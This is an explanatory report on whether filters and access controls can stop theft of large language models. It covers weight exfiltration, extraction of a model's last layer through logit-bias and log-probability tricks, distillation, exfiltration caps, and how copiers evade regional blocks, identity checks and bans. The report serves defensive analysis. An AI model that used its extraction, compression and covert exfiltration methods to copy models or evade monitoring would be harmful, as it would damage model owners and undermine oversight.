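# Can filters and access controls prevent the theft of AI models, and must deployed systems be monitored rather than patched?

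## What is model theft, and which defences are meant to stop it?

Model theft is taking an AI model's parameters, or making a working imitation of its abilities, without the owner's permission. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in answer to text. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND on how to secure such models, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers sell access to their models over the internet, so a customer can put any question to a model, keep the answers and train another model on them.

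This report examines two claims about protecting AI models. The first is that filters and access controls can prevent theft. A filter is a rule or an automatic classifier that blocks a prompt or an answer because of its content, and access control is any limit on who may use a system, from where and how much. The second claim is that there are effectively unlimited ways to attack a language model, whether to steal it or for any other purpose, so patches will never fix them all and operators must monitor their models for as long as they run them. Both claims apply terms from ordinary computer security to an unusual kind of software, so whether they are true depends largely on how those terms are defined.

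### Three ways to take a model

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. The most direct way to steal a model is to break in and copy that file. According to a RAND study, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which the study put at under half a US cent per thousand word-pieces of text, and the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The study lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, and most would be familiar to any security team, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked, and the copies could not be recalled.

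An attacker can also steal weights without breaking in. Every answer a model gives depends on its weights and so carries a little information about them, and with enough well-chosen queries the attacker can calculate some of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. But the last layer is a small part of the model, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

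Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier collects prompts and answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to answer in the same way. The student has its own weights, perhaps fewer of them and in a different arrangement. The method is common and mostly legitimate. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models this way, but also notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The two cases differ only in whether the model's owner gave permission, which cannot be determined from the procedure itself.

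The term "model extraction" has no settled meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses it in its classification of attacks on machine learning for queries aimed at a model's architecture and parameters. Zhao and colleagues also use it for the imitation of a model's abilities, and this broader sense is more useful for asking whether anyone can stop copying by query. They also include training-data extraction, which gets a model to repeat passages it memorised, and prompt extraction, which gets it to reveal the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt), but neither yields a model that can do the original's work. Stealing the know-how for building models is a separate matter. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that these techniques are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they can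 leak without anyone accessing a model.

### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens on average. The vocabulary is fixed in advance. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has roughly 100,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a list of a few thousand numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a matrix, which is the last layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered, and gets one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

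$$z = W \cdot g(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $g(x)$ the hidden state, $W$ the matrix, $z_i$ the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that token $i$ comes next. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

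The system then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, unless the operator sets the system to always take the most likely token. Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps towards an answer, before the answer itself.

Customers reach a hosted model through an API, an interface that at its simplest takes in a text prompt and returns text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists extra features that providers switch on or off. Customers may be able to set the randomness of the sampling, or supply the opening words of the answer for the model to continue. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, though many providers that used to offer these have since restricted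 them because of the extraction risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced raw reasoning traces with summaries for some of their models.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a copier wants a student model that is good at mathematics. A script asks the teacher model for the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, with the working shown. The teacher replies that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n* squared, so the sum is 400. The script saves the question and reply to a file as one finished training example.

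Training then runs the student over the question and the teacher's reply, token by token. At each position it looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and shifts the student's weights so as to raise it. If the student gave "400" a probability of 0.1, the penalty at that point is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. Added up over the whole file, this is the training loss:

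$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$D$ is the file of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of an answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The formula does not use the teacher's logits, so the plain text is enough to train on. The student can learn more if the API also returns log-probabilities, which show how the teacher ranked the tokens it did not choose. It can also learn more from a reasoning trace, because it then practises the steps along with the result.

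*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) reports a run of this kind, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about half its size, as the student. This was not theft, because the developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, publishes the weights of both models. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming, 4,000 open-ended) and trained the student on them in three passes. The student then solved 67.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems and 91.5% of 164 programming tasks. Jiang chose a student that was already capable, so these scores do not measure how much it gained from the teacher. Jiang estimates that a few thousand queries cost tens of dollars.

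### Where each defence acts

The defences sit at different points on the path that a prompt travels.

| Point on the path | Defence | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Access control | Limits who may send prompts, from where and how many | Identity checks, regional bans, rate limits |
| At the prompt or the answer | Filter | Blocks text because of its content | A classifier that stops requests for help with weapons |
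| On the answer's way out | Output-side defence | Changes or withholds part of what the model wrote | Paraphrasing, summarised reasoning traces, no log-probabilities |
| Across many requests | Monitoring | Looks for patterns over accounts and time | An alert when hundreds of accounts send the same task |
| After copying | Attribution | Ties a copy, or a copying campaign, to whoever made it | Watermarks that persist in the student, network and payment records |

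The question about odd numbers would pass any content filter, and should, because it is harmless and thousands of schoolchildren might ask it. Jiang calls a distillation query indistinguishable from a legitimate one from the API's side. Anthropic gives a similar example from its own traffic, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which looks benign until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The usual safety filter judges one text at a time for harm, so it isn't designed to detect copying. Anthropic says it has built a classifier for prompts that try to draw out reasoning traces, but this covers only one copying technique and would not flag ordinary questions like the one about odd numbers.

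Output-side defences let the prompt through but try to make the response less useful for training another model. In Jiang's scheme, the teacher model writes an answer and a separate step transforms it before the customer receives it. The step may paraphrase the answer, occasionally replace it with a wrong one, cut it short, or remove the reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, reword the reasoning trace while keeping the answer correct. Honest customers also get the altered text unless the provider knows which customers are honest. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, apply their defence, a change in the model's writing style, to malicious queries, so something else has to identify those queries first.

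Ma and colleagues also use their rewritten traces to plant a watermark, a statistical signature that a student model picks up in training, and they report that they can detect it with essentially no false alarms. This kind of attribution could support a lawsuit or a ban, but it can't prevent the theft because the student has already been trained.

Most of the table does not apply to theft of the weight file itself, because an intruder on the company's servers sends no prompts and reads no answers. The access controls that matter there are the ones on employees, machines and passwords. Evidence that a company keeps out fraudulent customers therefore does not show that it keeps out spies. Because "access control" covers both kinds of protection, the claim that access controls prevent theft is easy to apply too broadly.

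### Threat models, patches and monitoring

RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short entry in a guide to AI security, says that copying a model by querying it is relatively easy without safeguards such as access controls or query limits. But NIST says that motivated and well-resourced attackers can still get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

A threat model states what a defence protects, from whom, and what resources the attacker is assumed to have. For distillation, Libon and colleagues describe it with three items: a query budget $Q$ (how many calls the attacker can make), a data budget $D$ (how many different prompts the attacker has, not to be confused with the file $D$ in the loss), and an interface profile $P$ (what the API accepts and returns). Jiang's attacker asks each of 10,000 questions once and sees only text, so $Q$ and $D$ are both 10,000. If the same attacker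 asks every question four times, $Q$ rises to 40,000 while $D$ stays the same, and the attacker can compare the four answers and discard one that disagrees with the rest. A defence that occasionally returns wrong answers might therefore work in the first case and fail in the second, so the claim that a defence works means little without a stated threat model.

A patch is a change that removes one known weakness from a system. In ordinary software, for example, a website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name. A visitor who types a fragment of command language can then retrieve other people's records, which is called SQL injection. The patch changes a few lines of code to send the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database always treats it as data. An engineer can verify the patch by replaying the old attack and watching it fail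 and, more importantly, by briefly inspecting the changed lines to confirm that they handle every possible name safely.

NIST itself compares this problem to SQL injection, because language models also receive data and instructions through the same channel. But developers can't fix a language model by changing a few lines of code. A developer who learns of a prompt that gets around a safety rule can block that wording or train the model further until it refuses. Replaying the prompt then shows a refusal, but responses are generated randomly, so one refusal doesn't guarantee another. There is also no code the developer could read to confirm that every rewording fails. NIST makes a related point that randomness in machine learning makes verification harder when an attacker has tampered with a model.

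Some weaknesses in a deployed model can still be patched. The API around it is ordinary software, and after Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or raise its cost. Conventional software also never stops needing patches. RAND's list of attack routes includes flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered and flaws with a patch that the victim never installed. If "cannot be patched for good" only means that new weaknesses will keep turning up, it is also true of every web browser. The case for relying on monitoring depends on something close to a stronger claim, that a developer cannot verifiably fix even one known weakness in a model's behaviour.

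Monitoring means watching a system's use in real time to detect and interrupt abuse. Unlike a patch, it leaves the weakness open, and the provider tries to catch people exploiting it. This requires abuse to look different from normal use, which Zhao and colleagues single out as the hard part, since attackers can imitate ordinary customers and some ordinary customers behave oddly. The provider also has to detect the abuse early. Someone copying a model with 10,000 planned questions loses most of the training set if the provider cuts them off after 1,000, but only an account if it cuts them off after the last one. The provider cannot monitor the use of a stolen weight file, because the thief runs it on their own machines.

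## How much of a model can be copied by querying it?

Researchers have recovered all the parameters of small prediction models by querying them, but only the last layer of large language models. Anyone who wants to copy more of a large language model has to imitate its abilities instead.

### Exact copies of small models

In 2016, Amazon, Google and several smaller companies already hosted prediction models that customers could query over the internet. These models did narrow jobs such as recognising handwritten digits. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a customer could often work out such a model exactly. The easiest target was logistic regression, which takes a list $x$ of $d$ numbers describing a case and returns the probability $p$ that the case belongs to some class:

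$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each query gives the copier one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights in $w$ and the unknown constant $\beta$, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to solve for them all. Suppose a spam filter's only input is the number of links in a message. If the API returns 0.12 for a message with no links and 0.27 for a message with one, the right-hand side is about −2 in the first case and −1 in the second. So $\beta$ is about −2 and $w$ is about 1, and the copier can now run the filter without paying for it.

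Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's, then tried to copy them. On Amazon's service they copied a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Their copy of a small neural network with 2,225 parameters agreed with the original on 98.2% of test cases after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. For logistic regression, the number of queries depended only on the size of the model, so a model that was expensive to train was no harder to copy than a cheap one of the same size.

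All of these attacks used the exact probabilities that the services returned. When the researchers used only the predicted class, they still matched more than 99% of the original model's predictions, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Withholding the probabilities would have made copying harder without preventing it.

### The last layer of a language model

These methods don't carry over to language models, which have billions of parameters in many nonlinear layers. Language models also take words as input, so the copier can't change an input by a tiny amount to see how the output changes. Carlini and colleagues avoided these problems by starting with the last layer, where the model multiplies its hidden state by the matrix $W$ to get the logits. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the $h$ numbers in the hidden state, and $h$ is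 much smaller than the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, $h$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

A toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows why this matters. A copier sends it three prompts and sees only the logits, which are in the last three columns of the table. The copier can't see the rows of $W$ or the hidden states, which are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

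| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, the logit for prompt 3 is the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1. A relation like this must exist because the hidden state has only two numbers. Any third hidden state is therefore a combination of two independent ones, and the matrix multiplication preserves that combination in the logits. However many prompts the copier sends, the logits will never contain more than two independent columns, so the copier can conclude that the hidden size is 2.

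For a real model, the copier puts the logits from $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank, or number of independent columns, reaches $h$ once the copier has sent slightly more than $h$ varied prompts, if $W$ and the hidden states use all $h$ dimensions.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The copier therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how much of the data lies along each direction. In the toy case, the singular values are about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. With rounding errors the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the copier looks for the point where the values drop sharply.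 Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose sizes they could check, and for five of them their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The decomposition also recovers the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. If the copier keeps only the $h$ large singular values, then

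$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = W G$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The toy model shows what this ambiguity means. The copier can simply declare the columns for prompts 1 and 2 to be the last layer, and say that the hidden states were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). This made-up model produces exactly the same logits as the real one. Queries alone can never tell the two apart, and Carlini and colleagues prove that some ambiguity of this kind remains for all the common transformer designs.

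### Getting the logits out of the API

No commercial API that they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, which is useful for encouraging or blocking particular words. The copier could combine the two features. Adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens pushed them into the top five, beside the token $R$ that was already the favourite. All five log-probabilities $y$ contain the same normalising term, which cancels when the copier subtracts one from another:

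$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

For prompt 1 in the toy model, the favourite is D with a logit of 4, and E has a logit of −1. A bias of 10 raises E's logit to 9, so its log-probability is now 5 higher than D's. Subtracting the bias gives the true gap of −5. The copier repeats this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, to get every logit relative to the favourite's, which is enough for the attack. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because the copier needs the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens per prompt.

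With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Finding the size (US dollars) | Copying the last layer (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

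OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of logits from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty data would only make the estimate too high. OpenAI has kept the number secret, so outsiders can't check this guess.

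The last layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy the earlier layers, which are nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer they had copied.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better technique would not be enough to overcome the obstacle. In a toy network, Khilar altered a matrix in the layer below in ways that involved 1,792 of its 2,048 free parameters, and every output stayed the same. Those parameters only affected kinds of input that never occurred, so no outside observer could have recovered them. The example is artificial because Khilar confined the inputs to 8 of 64 dimensions, and no one has yet proved that recovery is impossible for realistic models. The result is also less reassuring for a model's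 owner than it may seem, because a copier who wants a working model can do without parameters that don't affect any output.

### Closing the leak

After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities that the API returns. A user in the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March and asked for a workaround, because they had been using the bias to track the probabilities of particular tokens. The change happened on about 4 March 2024, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* Honest customers therefore lost a useful feature, though they could still use the bias to steer the model's word choice.

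Under the new rules, the subtraction above no longer works for tokens outside the top five, but a slower method does. The copier can set the API to always pick the most likely token, then raise the bias on another token until the API picks that one instead. The bias needed to cause the switch equals the gap between the two logits. The best version Carlini and colleagues found needs 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the original attack's 0.25.

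They also calculated how much the slower method could improve. Each query reveals only which token scored highest, which is at most 17 bits of information when there are 100,000 tokens. If the logits are unrelated to one another, the method uses no more than twice the minimum number of queries. Removing the logit bias entirely would block this method too, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to get the full outputs without it.

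Other defences leave more of the API intact. Carlini and colleagues suggest padding the last layer with extra dimensions that have almost no effect on the output, and they show how this could make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. A provider could also add random noise to the logits. Khilar tested this on a toy model and could still read the hidden size when the noise was about as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

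OpenAI has restricted log-probabilities much more broadly since then. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only with the reasoning effort set to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, does not have. OpenAI gives no reason for these restrictions, so they may be unrelated to theft. Its help pages still document the logit bias.

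This was an ordinary patch. Engineers could identify the two API settings that caused the leak, the fix changed how those settings interact without retraining the model, and algebra shows what an attacker can still learn. Other settings might leak the same information, and Carlini and colleagues mention unrestricted control over the randomness of sampling as one possibility. But providers can restrict those settings too, because most customers only want the text. They can also hide the reasoning that comes before an answer, but they have to give paying customers the answer itself.

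### What a student gains from answers

A large model's answers alone carry far too little information to copy it exactly. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, at 16 bits each, total 112 billion bits. Determining them all would take at least 7.5 billion tokens of answers, assuming that no weight can be worked out from the others. The actual number would be much higher, since most tokens in a text are fairly predictable and carry only a few bits.

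Imitation avoids this problem because the student usually starts as a trained model that can already use the language and answer many questions about the world, so the teacher's answers only have to adjust it. This can be done on modest hardware. The experiments in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which included a three-billion-parameter student, used two data-centre graphics processors per training run.

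How much a student gains is hard to establish. A high score after training means little unless the researchers also report the same student's score before training. Training several students on the same questions with different teachers also helps.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) makes a comparison of this second kind. Its student models, each with fewer than one billion parameters, learned to summarise and classify articles from teachers' answers about 401 articles. One teacher was a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, another was an ordinary model of the same size, and the third was a commercial pipeline built around a 120-billion-parameter model, which also generated extra training examples.

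The student of the reasoning model wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1 against 71.0 for the student of the large pipeline. On classification, the pipeline's student scored highest, with 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two. How much a student gains from a teacher can therefore depend on the task.

The students seem to have picked up how specific their teachers' answers were. When graders checked whether the takeaways from each article were specific, the reasoning model's student scored 68.5 and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's student scored 16.5. The reasoning teacher had filled its answers with concrete examples, while the ordinary one had written vaguely. The ability to judge how deep an article goes was apparently harder to pass on, since only the pipeline's student did this better than a program that always gives the most common label. The pipeline had both a larger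 teacher and extra examples, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

The student's own strength also matters, although the best recent evidence on this comes from a method that most copiers can't use. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. An API that returns only answers doesn't provide these probabilities. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that a student with half a billion parameters improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems after learning this way from a model three times its size. It solved about 60 more problems than before but still failed more than half of them.

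*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares teachers for student models of two sizes. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the most useful training signal came from the student model itself when it was shown a correct solution. By the paper's measure, this signal was two to three times better than that from larger outside models. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an outside teacher with 8 billion parameters was best on a set of yes-or-no questions.

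The paper's explanation is that the small student couldn't follow reasoning so different from its own. The result measures the quality of the training signal, not the student's final accuracy, so it doesn't prove that the larger student ended up better. But if the pattern also holds for training on plain answers, copiers that already have a fairly good model have the most to gain from a leading one.

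Copying a logistic regression model takes $d+1$ queries, but no such formula exists for imitation. Zhao and colleagues write that early methods needed millions of queries, and that newer ones need far fewer because they choose prompts that reveal more about the model. The number also depends on the scope of the copy. A few hundred articles were enough to teach one style of summary, while Jiang used 10,000 prompts for a broader set of tasks.

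The training file also limits what a student can learn, because it contains no direct information about how the teacher would answer questions outside the file. A student trained on mathematics may improve at related tasks, but it will answer questions about contract law mostly from its own earlier training.

### Equal scores and faithful copies

A student model can match its teacher's score on a test while giving different answers. If each solves 70 out of 100 problems, they might both be right on as few as 40, with exactly one of them right on each of the other 60. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, meaning that the stolen model performs as well as the original on some set of tasks, from fidelity, meaning that it gives the same outputs on all inputs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a copy can predict the truth better than the original does while matching the original's outputs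 poorly. Zhao and colleagues cite an imitation attack in which students surpassed their teachers.

If a rival's model suddenly matches a leading one on benchmarks, the rival may have copied it or trained a good model independently. Identical mistakes on unusual questions would be better evidence of copying than equal scores, since independently trained models are less likely to share them.

The kind of copy a thief needs depends on how the thief plans to use it. A company that wants to sell a programming assistant needs accuracy on programming tasks, but doesn't need to reproduce the original's exact wording or errors. Somebody who wants to attack the original needs more fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a spammer who copies a spam filter to find messages that get past it, which only works if the copy makes the same mistakes as the original. Imitation can sometimes provide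 this fidelity too. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which copies of language models were vulnerable to the same kind of deliberately misleading inputs as the originals, even though the copiers had seen only the originals' responses.

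## Do access controls keep copiers out?

Access controls have not kept copiers away from the leading commercial models. In two 2026 reports, Anthropic attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to companies it refuses to serve. In 2025 and 2026, specialists who judged the protection of the weight files themselves thought it might stop many criminals but not the most capable governments.

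### Security levels for the weights

Guarding a weight file is ordinary computer security. In a 2024 study, RAND proposed five security levels for this work after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a log of who opens sensitive files |
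| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

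Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight, because state hackers may know ways through some layers that nobody else has discovered. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

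In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as guidance and does not certify anyone, so a claim that a company has reached SL3 is a judgement about how an attack would turn out.

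### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a thief who breaks in over the network has to send all of that out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A hardware cap on outgoing data therefore limits the theft even if nobody has noticed the intruder.

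Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the cap is one megabit per second:

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 93\ \text{days}$$

Sending the same file over an uncapped gigabit connection would take a little over two hours, while the cap gives the security team three months to notice the transfer.

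A thief can save time by compressing the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that a thief can compress weights much more heavily than a company that has to run the model, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size would cut the 93 days to about six.

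The experiments support this better for some models than for others. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to about 1.15. After repair training, it scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress better because the numerical errors were smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they didn't test the compressed model's abilities.

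The cap must also be high enough to serve legitimate users. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. One megabit per second would then serve 360,000 users. A service with 100 million such users would need about 280 megabits per second, and a cap that high would let a thief send out a terabyte in eight hours.

A thief who filled the whole connection would cut off everyone else's answers and reveal the theft. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the thief hides the stolen data inside answers to accounts that the thief controls. The theft then takes $T$ days:

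$$T = \frac{M \, c}{E \, N \, s}$$

Here $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ is the fraction that remains after compression, $E$ is the number of bits each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief controls, and $s$ is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth, the formula gives these times:

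| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, the text-only theft succeeds 0.25% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. A real theft would probably take longer than the table's estimate, because the number of accounts and the hidden share are both upper estimates and compression this heavy would significantly degrade the stolen model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already fallen to 48.4% at a slightly milder setting.

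The table also shows that adding images and audio helps the thief as much as compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that send these larger files. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes another approach, checking the model's answers, which is meant to make a covert theft take days or years rather than minutes or hours.

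RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful. Judging by the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different system, because a research cluster used by a few hundred employees can manage with a very slow connection but a mass-market service can't.

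*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a compromise in which the strongest model sits behind a tight cap on outgoing data and sends only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving their SL5 network no outside customers. They also concede in their draft that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A network cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

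### What level developers have reached

Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers, which SL2 rules out. Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, so she knows the companies well but has a reason to stress how far they have to go.

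Anthropic's policy pointed to a similar level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that the company's ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The list included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It left out states that invent a new attack for a particular target, and Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard for them.

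Assessments from 2026 give no more reason for confidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Thiergart and colleagues published only a first draft of their standard in March 2026, and they aim for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

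An absence of publicly reported thefts would not prove that the defences are adequate, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Four controls on the API

Someone who wants to distil a model needs only an account. Providers try to prevent distillation with regional blocks, identity checks, rate limits and bans.

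A regional block refuses requests from certain countries, usually based on the network address they come from. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Copiers get round this with proxy services, which forward requests through their own accounts from an address in a permitted country. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of 5,380 accounts that the company linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

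Proxy operators use false identities and stolen payment cards to get around identity checks. They also use stolen API keys, the codes that software uses to log in, which work because their real owners have already passed the check. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. By September, its systems could also require proof of identity from accounts that looked suspicious. Anthropic does not say how many copiers these measures stopped.

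A provider can ban an account after detecting abuse, but a proxy operator with spare accounts can move the traffic to them. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. In a later campaign, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly switched to a second pool of accounts.

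Bans have the same weakness outside distillation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

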